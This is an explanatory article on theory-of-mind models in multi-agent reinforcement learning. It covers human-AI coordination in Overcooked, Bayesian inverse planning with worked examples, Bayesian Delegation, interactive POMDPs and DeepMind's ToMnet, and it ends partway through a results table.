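# Theory-of-mind models of other agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and their use to show people what an AI partner will do

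## What is a theory-of-mind model of another agent?

A theory-of-mind model uses an agent's observed behaviour to infer what that agent wants, believes or will do next. The idea comes from psychology, where it began with the question of whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Artificial intelligence researchers have since applied it to settings where several agents act at once and the success of each depends on the others. The observer and the agent it observes can each be a person, a robot or a program in a game.

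Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, give the example of a human and a robot on either side of an obstacle in a narrow space. Each has to get to where the other is standing. On the map, one route runs above the obstacle and one below it, and they collide if both take the same route. The human needs to know the robot's plan, because the map alone does not show which route the robot will take. But a robot whose controller outputs one movement at a time may have no plan to display. Wang and colleagues therefore train a separate model on records of the robot's past behaviour to predict its next moves. If the model predicts left, up, left, the human can tell that the robot is about to take the upper route, and can take the lower one.

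### Agents that share a world and a score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one full run of the task. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents act in the same environment, so the next state depends on what all of them do.

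For two cooperating players, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write this down as a Markov game, a game in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, a reward function R that pays the players jointly, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon H at which the episode ends. If one player follows policy c and the partner follows policy p, the value of the pair is the expected sum of rewards:

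V(c, p) = E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ], for t from 0 to H

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the first player's action and bₜ the partner's. Every term depends on both players, so a policy can be scored only with a given partner.

Seen from one player's side, the partner is a part of the environment. The chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over every action b open to the partner

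Suppose the robot in the narrow space takes the upper route nine times in ten. A human who always takes the lower route then gets past nine times in ten. If more training makes the robot take the upper route only two times in ten, the human's same move works only two times in ten, although the space hasn't changed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. A partner that is still learning causes this change within a single training run. Switching partners causes it immediately, even if neither partner learns anything.

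Partial observability also makes prediction harder, because an agent often sees only part of the state. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) gives every agent its own observation function, which maps the true state to what that agent can see, so two agents in the same maze may see different amounts of their surroundings. The observer sees the whole maze and every move, but has no access to the agent's policy or rewards. It may therefore know more about the world than the agent, and its predictions have to account for what the agent can't see.

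### The kitchen and the partners in it

Much of the research on cooperation with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers have since used it to study cooperation with new partners. Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They fetch onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, lift it out with a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out. Each chef has six actions: moving in one of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on the cell the chef is facing. The chefs cannot stand in the same cell, and if both try to enter the same one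 at once, neither moves.

The layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the chefs constantly get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, pairs who pass onions across the counter do better than pairs who carry them round it. Details vary between versions (some kitchens serve tomato soup), but the chefs always share one score.

The simplest way to train an agent for this game is self-play, in which the agent's partner is a copy of itself. Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why that success may not carry over to cooperative games. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent chooses the branch where good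 joint play would earn 8 points, but the human then makes the wrong move and the team gets 1, the worst possible result. Unlike an opponent's mistake, which can only help the agent, a partner's mistake hurts it, and does the most harm when the agent has not allowed for it.

Zero-shot coordination is the harder task of cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no practice games first. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, address it with a method they call fictitious co-play. They train 32 agents separately by self-play and keep three versions of each, one untrained, one halfway to its final score and one finished. Then they freeze these versions and train a new agent to do as well as it can with all of them. Separately trained agents settle on different conventions, such as whether to pass an oncoming chef on the left or the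 right, and the unfinished versions stand in for clumsy or inexperienced partners. With a partner that acted at random, the new agent's team delivered an average of 8.6 soups per episode, compared with 1.0 when the unfinished versions were left out of training.

Training with varied partners can still leave an agent unprepared for unfamiliar preferences or environments. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where onion soup takes fewer steps, so all the training partners make it. When a human who dislikes onions goes for the tomatoes, the fictitious co-play agent keeps adding onions, and the pot ends up with a worthless mixture. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play in a single kitchen failed in 100 new kitchens. Their own agent, trained with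 many partners across many kitchens, did best in those new kitchens. It also scored highest with the 73 people who tried it and its rivals in two of the standard layouts.

Training of this kind prepares an agent for many possible partners. The agent must still infer which of them it is working with now and what that partner is trying to do. Psychologists already had the term "theory of mind" for this kind of inference.

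### Actions, goals and beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who studied chimpanzees, wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* credits their study with coining the term.

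In the study, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The experimenter paused each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that she thought the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that the experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, that Sarah recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. The same doubt applies to today's artificial predictors, which may also only be completing familiar sequences.

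An observer of a chef in Overcooked can try to predict three things. The most direct is the chef's next actions. Wang and colleagues draw this prediction on the screen as a trail of arrows, which in their example run right, right, up. This prediction is easy to check by watching what the chef does next.

A model can also represent the chef's goal or current subtask, such as "fetch an onion" or "plate the soup", which is one step further from the visible behaviour. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020) presents an agent for a similar kitchen that infers its partner's subtask from the partner's last move. A chef with empty hands who walks past the onions towards the dishes is probably about to plate a soup. Several goals may start with the same step, and one goal may be reached by several paths. A forecast of the goal reaches further ahead than a forecast of the next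 steps. An observer who has identified the goal "onion into the top-left pot" can also guess what the chef will do if someone blocks the direct way.

A deeper model also includes the other agent's beliefs. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives the example of a player's belief that "my partner will cook the beef". A player who believes this may leave the beef alone and do something else. An observer who knows only that the player wants to finish the order will not understand why. Beliefs can also be false, and psychologists have long treated understanding false beliefs as strong evidence of a mature theory of mind. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic test, in which Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the toy to a box. Someone who understands that Sally still believes the toy is in the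 basket will predict that she looks there. The kitchen equivalent would be a chef who leaves a clean dish on a counter, goes behind a wall, and walks back to that counter after the partner has taken the dish.

In standard Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, so they rarely hold false beliefs about where things are. A researcher who wants to study such beliefs has to restrict what the chefs can see. But even players who see everything can have false expectations about each other. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when a human stands near the dishes and a finished soup while the AI faces a half-full pot. The layout makes it quicker for the human to add the onion and the AI to serve. An AI that expects the human to play optimally therefore goes to get a dish, but the human has gone for one too.

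An observer needs to consider more than an agent's last few moves to infer what it believes. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, argue that a person's belief depends on what information they have come across, in what order, from whom and how credible it was. In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has seen only the label, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts had told her beforehand that it contained popcorn, she would believe that instead, even though she saw the same label on the same bag.

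### Does predicting actions deserve the name?

Researchers disagree about how much of this a model must do before it counts as having a theory of mind. Stricter definitions require it to reason about mental states. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes theory of mind as making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about things nobody can observe, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) cites a similar definition, which allows many kinds of system but requires that the system postulate "unobservable inner states" that affect behaviour. Gurney and Marsella use a still narrower definition, in which theory of mind works out what someone believes, and predicting actions is a separate, later process that uses the result.

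The best evidence for the strict view is that a program can predict behaviour well without representing mental states. Van der Meulen and colleagues point to Maia, a chess program trained on human games. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts the human player's choice about half the time, though it contains no explicit account of what the player is thinking. They also cite a model of the negotiation game Coloured Trails that learned from records of human play and did about as well as an earlier model with explicit theory of mind. Povinelli and Vonk make a similar point about primates in *Chimpanzee minds*. They suggest that a chimpanzee that has seen enough bristling hair and pursed lips can form the category "threat display" and expect a charge, without thinking about the other animal's mind.

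Rabinowitz and colleagues, by contrast, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in judging a model of another agent by how useful it is for tasks such as prediction and planning. They do not require it to match the agent's internal workings, since people understand one another without knowing what the other's neurons are doing. Their system, ToMnet, is a neural network that learns to predict unfamiliar agents from their past behaviour, and its outputs range from single actions to beliefs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is similarly practical. It describes one of the main tests of theory of mind, in which an agent predicts what the others will do next and the size of its errors gives a rough measure of how deficient its theory of mind is.

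A formal definition from June 2026 might have settled the matter, and comes close to doing so in favour of the looser party. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping f that takes an agent a in an environment e and returns a model m. The model m in turn takes the environment and returns a collection o of "insights" about the agent:

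f: (a, e) → m, and m: e → o

A network that outputs only the next action fits Cuzzolin's definition of m, because his examples of insights include the agent's most likely future decision, as well as its intention and emotional state. But such a network falls short of the principles he gives alongside the definition. One of them is that theory of mind has many kinds of output, none of them privileged. He contrasts this with trajectory prediction, which forecasts where a pedestrian or car will go but cannot explain why, and explanation is his stated reason for wanting a theory-of-mind model.

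Cuzzolin also observes that nobody has a supply of true mental states to train a model on, so a machine, like a child, mostly has to learn from the gap between what it predicted and what the other agent did. This supports the looser definition. If both kinds of model learn only from behaviour, they can't be distinguished by their training target, only by what they have learned in order to predict well. Zhang and colleagues also trained their cooking agent to predict the next state of the game, which it cannot do well without some information about the partner's coming move. They found that the trained network represented how skilled the partner was, although it had only been asked to predict the next state in this side task. Skill is neither a belief nor a desire, so the finding won't persuade readers who hold the stricter definition, but it makes it harder to assume that a network which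 outputs only predictions has learned nothing about the partner beyond surface habits.

Premack and Woodruff's distinction between familiar and novel situations is probably the most useful one here. They thought that people and animals alike predict by association in familiar situations, and that a theory becomes useful when the situation is new. For a human at the obstacle who needs to know whether the robot will go above or below, a predictor that has only learned the robot's habits is good enough, as long as the robot and the room resemble those in the records. If someone moves the obstacle, a model of what the robot is trying to reach deserves more trust. Researchers also use the term "theory of mind" loosely. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the complaint that the concept has become too broad and that many of the things researchers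 measure under it have no clear tie to mental states. Wang and colleagues call their predictor a theory-of-mind model although it outputs only actions. When its arrows point right, right, up, the person at the screen has to infer that the chef means to fill the top-left pot.

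## How can a teammate's goal be inferred from its actions?

Someone who looks at a trail of arrows and names the pot that the chef means to fill is inferring a goal from actions. Bayesian inverse planning does this by calculation. It reverses ordinary planning, which works out the actions that would reach a given goal, and instead works out which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision, which reverses computer graphics by recovering a scene from an image. An image can fit more than one scene, and actions can fit more than one goal, so an observer also needs some idea of which goals are likely before seeing the actions.

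### From a planner to a probability

The modeller first lists the goals the agent might have and gives each goal g a prior probability, P(g), which is how likely it is before the agent has moved. For each goal, a planner computes Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s to an agent pursuing g. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1, this value is minus the number of steps the agent will need to reach the goal if it starts with that action.

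A rule called softmax turns the values into probabilities, so that better actions are likelier but worse ones remain possible:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′)), summed over every action a′ open to the agent

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing the best action every time. Once the agent has acted, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each goal:

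P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) · P(g′), summed over every goal g′ on the list

The result serves as the prior for the next step, and the observer repeats the calculation for as long as the agent keeps moving.

Suppose a chef can step left or right. Goal A is to fetch an onion from the left. Goal B is to fetch a dish from the right, though the chef can also reach the dishes by a somewhat longer route round the left. The planner finds that stepping left is better than stepping right by 1.39 units under goal A and worse by 0.85 units under goal B. With β = 1, softmax gives a step left a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. If the two goals start out equally likely and the chef steps left, then

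P(A | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the same probabilities hold at the next step, a second step left raises the probability of A to about 0.88. Each step left multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each step right multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. If the chef goes left and then right, the probability of A is 0.43, slightly lower than that of B. The prior matters most at the start. An observer who started with a probability of 0.2 for A would reach 0.40 after one step left and 0.64 after two.

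A noisier agent reveals its goal more slowly. If β falls to 0.5, a step left has a probability of 0.67 under A and 0.40 under B, so it is weaker evidence of the chef's goal. The probability of A then rises to 0.63 after one step and 0.74 after two, and the chef must take five steps left before it passes 0.9, compared with three before. At β = 0 the observer learns nothing however long the chef walks. The observer also has to choose β, and will become confident too soon if it is set too high for a careless chef.

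### How closely the method matches human judgement

The chef in this example can see the whole kitchen. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to agents with a restricted view, whose beliefs the observer must also infer. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this say that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

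The model reaches the same answer by treating the student as a planner in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the full state, so it keeps a probability for each state it might be in and updates these as it looks around. For a single action, the observer's calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

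From right to left, the terms stand for what the observer assumed beforehand, what the student could see from where he stood, how that changed his belief, and how likely the action was given the changed belief and his desires. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he hoped for something better, and turning back makes sense only if the Lebanese truck wasn't better.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of this kind and rated how much the walker liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw only a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions of it and with a rule that used only cues from the walker's movement, such as whether he was heading towards a truck. The table shows each model's correlation with the average human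 judgement, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue rule did as well as the full model on beliefs, so the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer a model of the walker's mind. The hidden-cart task gives a better reason, because the cue rule did much worse than the full model there, even though the researchers had fitted 48 separate weights for it. The full model needed no redesign for the new task.

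These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers generated 78 scenarios for the first experiment but left out five in which the walker's behaviour did not fit the assumption that he was rational, and inverse planning should do worst in those cases. The correlations also measure only agreement with human observers, since the walkers were triangles on a screen with no real desires to infer correctly. A teammate does have a goal, and the practical question is whether inferring it helps the team.

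### Planning agents that watch their partners

Lim, Tio and Ong's *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* studied this question with people in a kitchen game where onions must be chopped before they go in the pot. Serving a soup earns 150 points, minus one for every time step the order has waited. The researchers built two planning agents. The basic one weighs the reward for each available subtask against the distance to it, picks a subtask by softmax and takes the shortest path there, without considering its partner's intentions.

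The second agent adds inverse planning. It first treats all of its partner's possible subtasks as equally likely. It then simulates each subtask a hundred times from the partner's position and counts how often the simulation produces the step the partner just took. If both chefs seem to be after the same subtask and the partner would gain more from it, the agent drops that subtask and picks another. Every chef gets the same reward for a given subtask, so the closer chef would gain more.

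The study had 111 participants: 27 played with the basic agent, 28 played with the agent that inferred intentions, and the rest played in 28 human pairs who were not allowed to communicate. Everyone played in five kitchens for 500 time steps each. Teams with the inferring agent scored about 122 points more per game than teams with the basic one (95% confidence interval 70 to 174), a little less than the value of one promptly served soup. Human pairs scored highest. The inferring agent helped most in kitchens with long distances between subtasks, where two chefs waste the most steps when they go for the same onion.

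The benefit grew when both partners could infer each other's intentions. In simulations without people, replacing one member of a basic pair with an inferring agent added 27 points, and replacing the other added 61 more. But the basic agent ignored its partner's intentions, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from Bayesian inference and how much from simply leaving each job to whoever is closer. Lim, Tio and Ong point out that their coordination rule comes down to this heuristic. An agent that always expected its partner to go for the nearest subtask would have been a stronger baseline.

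A rule for giving up subtasks helps chefs divide the work, but not share a job. If a counter separates the tomatoes from the knife, one chef has to pass the tomato across and the other has to chop it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, handle both cases with an algorithm they call Bayesian Delegation. Each agent infers an allocation, meaning an assignment of every agent, itself included, to a subtask. With two agents and two subtasks there are four allocations: two in which the agents split the work and two in which they do the same subtask together. The probability of an allocation x after a history H of observed states and actions is

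P(x | H) ∝ P(x) · Π exp(β · Q(s, a)), multiplied over every time step and every agent

where Q(s, a) is the value of an agent's action a for the subtask that x assigns to it. The prior P(x) is zero if a subtask cannot start yet, as when the recipe calls for plating a tomato that nobody has chopped, and it is higher for allocations that the team can finish quickly. At each step, an agent takes the likeliest allocation and plans its own part. If the agents have separate subtasks, it predicts its partners' paths as though everyone else were standing still, and plans around them. If they share one, it imagines a single planner controlling them all and makes the moves which that planner would give it.

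The researchers tested the algorithm and four alternatives, each lacking some part of it, in three kitchens with three recipes. Teams of two agents using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 steps on average. Agents that started with the same prior but never updated it took 37.6 steps, and agents that updated but started with every allocation equally likely took 50.4. Greedy agents, which considered only their own quickest subtask, took 71.1. The gap between the two fastest methods is small, given their standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 steps. With two cooks, most of the advantage came from a sensible initial guess about who would do what, and watching the partner added little on average.

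Watching teammates helped more in larger teams and on harder recipes. With three cooks, Bayesian Delegation took 34.5 steps and the agents with fixed beliefs took 41.3. Salad in a fully divided kitchen was especially difficult, because cooks can assemble it in three orders and neither cook can finish it alone. If the two begin with different orders in mind, agents that never update their beliefs can only recover by luck. They also got stuck holding a plate and a lettuce, neither putting anything down for the other to pick up.

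The result for unfamiliar partners is weaker than the summary of the work suggests. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the same work, reports that Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps when paired with the other kinds of agent. The method with equal starting probabilities averaged 48.8, and both figures had a standard error of about 0.8. Both methods took far fewer steps than the greedy agents, which averaged 63.4, but these numbers do not show that Bayesian Delegation is the better partner of the two.

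Wu and colleagues also showed 60 people short scenes of two cooks at work and asked which subtask each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their answers better than any of the four alternatives did. The only parameter fitted to the human data was β.

### Reasoning about a partner who is reasoning about you

Lim, Tio and Ong's agents infer what a partner is doing but do not consider that the partner may be making inferences about them. This can matter at the obstacle in the narrow space, where the robot has to work out which route the person expects it to take in order to predict what the person will do. The person may also be trying to work out what the robot expects.

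Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, give this kind of reasoning a formal treatment, the interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world and treats everyone else as random noise in it. In an interactive POMDP, it assigns probabilities to interactive states:

IS = S × M

where S is the set of physical states and M is the set of possible models of the other agent. A model can be as simple as "picks every action equally often", or it can include the other agent's own beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may in turn concern the first agent, so the authors build the models up in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model describes its partner, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

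Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. A player can give up 1 point to listen for growls, which come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With two players, the tiger's position becomes random again whenever either opens a door. Each player also hears creaks that indicate, with 90% accuracy, whether the other has opened a door. A player who treats the other as noise assumes a fixed chance that a door opens on each turn. A player who models the other can work out that someone who has heard several growls from the left will soon open the right-hand door, and that earlier growls will then no longer indicate where the tiger is.

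This reasoning takes more computation at greater depth because solving one level means solving the level below for every model of the partner. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, reasoning to level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that means about 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is fixed, which means no efficient general method is known. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that an agent reasoning to any finite depth may mispredict a partner that reasons one level deeper. Unlimited depth would require an agent to model someone who models it completely, which leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

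Researchers have looked for versions that need less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other agent plans as though everyone could see the full state, so the time needed to predict that agent grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning. This assumption suits agents with good sensors but would be a poor one for an agent whose view is blocked by a wall. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) instead estimates the answer from random samples.

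Cooperative agents often limit how many levels deep they reason about each other. Lim, Tio and Ong use one level and cite earlier human studies in which one or two were enough. Wu and colleagues take a similar approach when agents work on separate subtasks. When agents share a subtask, each one imagines a joint planner and works out what the team should do, so it doesn't need nested reasoning.

How deeply people reason seems to depend on whom they think they are facing. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had people play repeated games against artificial agents that reasoned to different depths. Participants who believed they were playing another person beat the sophisticated agents, while those who believed they were gambling at a casino lost to them. In a kitchen where both players want the same soup, neither gains from outwitting the other, so there is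 less reason to use extra levels of reasoning.

### When the assumptions fail

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even when the true goal is missing. If a chef steps left twice just to get out of the way, the probability of "fetch an onion" still rises to 0.88. One remedy is to add an entry for "something else" under which every action is equally likely. If the three entries start out with equal probability, two steps left bring the onion to 0.65 and leave 0.26 for the unlisted goal, so the observer stays unsure. Wu and colleagues generate their list automatically from the recipe, which works because the cooks never want anything the recipe doesn't call for.

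Goals can also change. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter and set off on the next. A model with one fixed goal adapts slowly to such changes. In the chef example, after the chef takes five steps left, the dish becomes more likely than the onion only after four steps right. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum therefore include models in which the goal can change or contain subgoals. Wu and colleagues reset the prior whenever a subtask is finished. Lim, Tio and Ong use only the partner's last action, so their inference responds at once to a change but ignores earlier evidence.

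The assumption that people act almost rationally is harder to fix. Softmax allows for occasional slips in any direction, but not for the same mistake repeated. Suppose the chef wants a dish but wrongly thinks that something is blocking the way to the right. Each step along the longer route to the left then counts as evidence that the chef wants the onion, and the probability of that goal reaches 0.99 after five steps. Lowering β to 0.5 only delays the error, since the probability still reaches 0.93.

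A better reply is to model the cause of the mistake. If the agent has a false belief, the observer can add the hypothesis "wants a dish and thinks the right is blocked", as in the food-truck model. If the agent's thinking is limited, the observer can use a bounded planner with the same limit, such as one that looks only a few steps ahead or forgets part of the map. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that a model of another agent could include its processor speed and memory, which would improve the predictions but complicate the calculation. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* similarly suggests that human observers can narrow down their inferences by considering what kind of mind a particular person has.

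Besides taking more computing time, these richer models make it harder to identify the goal. Suppose the observer splits the probability of the dish equally between a chef who knows the way and one who thinks it is blocked, and gives the second a 0.8 chance of stepping left. After two steps left, the probability of the onion rises only to 0.64, compared with 0.88 under the simpler model. The lower figure better reflects the observer's uncertainty, but the observer has to watch for longer before acting on it. An observer who allows every combination of odd beliefs and limited planning can explain almost any path by almost any goal, so the goal it infers depends mainly on its prior.

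Some actions do not reveal an agent's goal, even when the agent is perfectly rational. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum mention a head chef who sends a cook for two eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. The action is equally likely under both goals, so observing it doesn't change their probabilities, whatever the value of β. In one of Wu and colleagues' scenes, a cook puts a tomato on the counter. The cook could be about to plate the tomato or chop the lettuce, and the next few steps show which. A partner who can't wait can do something useful under either goal, such as fetching a plate.

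All of these methods also need someone to supply the map, the rules of the game and a planner that can estimate the value of every action under every goal. This is manageable in a small kitchen, but Baker and colleagues warn that considering every combination of beliefs and desires could become intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that neural networks could learn to approximate the answers quickly. A network that learns directly from records of behaviour does not need a hand-written planner.

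## How can a network learn to predict agents it has never met?

Learned theory-of-mind models largely go back to ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2018. ToMnet trains on recordings of many agents and learns how agents of that sort tend to behave. It then needs only a few episodes of a new agent's behavior to infer how that agent differs from the rest. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because each training example is a small learning problem in which the network receives a few episodes from an unnamed agent and has to predict what that agent will do in a maze it has not yet entered.

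ToMnet does most of its computation during training. It then makes each prediction in a single pass through the network, whereas inverse planning runs a planner for every possible goal.

### Three connected networks

The mazes are 11 × 11 grids with walls and coloured objects. An agent can move in four directions or stay still. It consumes a coloured object by stepping onto it, which normally ends the episode.

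ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. The character net reads the agent's past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ)

Here f is the character net, τ₁ to τₙ are the trajectories of the past episodes, and e_char is the character embedding, a summary of the agent in two or eight numbers. (*ToMCAT* (2025), which extends the design to teams, averages the lists instead.)

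The mental state net takes the character embedding and the current episode up to the previous step, and produces a second summary, e_mental. For example, e_mental can record that the agent has already passed the object it likes and is now looking for something else.

The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the maze. It gives a probability for each of the agent's five possible next actions, and for each object the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. It also draws a map of where the agent will spend its time, called the successor representation:

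SR(s) = (1/Z) · Σ γᵏ · I(the agent is in cell s after k steps), summed over the remaining steps k

The indicator I is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Z scales the map so that its values add up to 1. γ sets how much weight later steps get. A cell the agent reaches after three steps counts an eighth as much as its current cell when γ = 0.5, and 97% as much when γ = 0.99. ToMnet produces three maps, for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

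Training compares these predictions with what the agent did and adjusts all three networks together. For the next action, the penalty, or loss, is

L = −log(probability that ToMnet gave to the action the agent took)

so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Nobody tells the character net what to record about an agent. It keeps whatever helps the prediction net to lower the loss.

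### What the network expects and what it has seen

ToMnet's trained weights correspond to the prior in inverse planning and hold the network's expectations for any agent from the training population. Its character embedding corresponds to the posterior, the updated estimate, and holds what the network has learned about one particular agent. If there are no past episodes, the embedding is zero and the network predicts from its weights and the current episode.

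To find out how well this imitates Bayes' rule, Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents so simple that they could calculate the right answer. Each agent had fixed probabilities for its five actions and ignored the maze. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities, whose parameter α controls how single-minded the agents are. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent repeats one favourite action, while at α = 3 most agents mix all five. If an agent has taken an action n times in N observed moves, the probability that it takes that action next is

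P = (n + α) / (N + 5α)

After the observer sees an agent move left once, the probability that the agent's next move is also left is 0.96 in the single-minded population but only 0.25 in the mixed one, barely above the initial 0.20. ToMnets trained on 1,000 agents from one population gave probabilities close to the exact ones for that population.

A ToMnet trained on both populations also learned to infer which one an agent belonged to. The researchers did not find this surprising, since earlier work had shown that networks trained to predict tend to approximate Bayesian inference. If the two populations are equally common, for example, Bayes' rule implies that an agent that moves left twice has a 79% chance of being single-minded, while an agent that makes two different moves has a 95% chance of being a mixer.

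In the same experiment, ToMnets trained on one population made worse predictions about the other. An observer trained on single-minded agents assigns a probability of 0.96 to the agent repeating its move, but agents from the mixed population do so only a quarter of the time.

### Agents with goals

The next agents were planners. Each one valued one of four objects far above the others, lost 0.01 reward for every move and took the best route. Given one full episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet sensibly predicted the agent's first move in a new maze, the object it would consume and its route. In another version, ToMnet was given a single move from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with every extra move. With no past moves, it still predicted that agents would leave corners and would take an object if that was the only one within reach.

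When the researchers limited ToMnet's character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the agents fell into groups according to the object they preferred. This happened even though ToMnet has no built-in variable for an agent's goal, and even when it was trained only to predict the next action.

The researchers then penalized a fifth of the agents 0.5 per move, so two moves cancelled out roughly the reward for the best object. These agents usually went for the closest object. After observing an agent walk a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out orange again from anywhere in the next maze. If the agent had instead taken the nearest object, a green one, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest object again rather than seek out green.

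These planners all chose the best route, which makes them easier to predict than most agents. The third set of experiments used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which had quirks. These agents earned one reward for reaching a star and another for then consuming their preferred object. Some were blind and received only their last action and reward as input. Others saw the 5 × 5 cells around them but had no memory, and the rest had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 others. The table shows its average loss on the new agents, where lower is better.

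| What the prediction net received | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Current state and current episode | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Current state and past episodes | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

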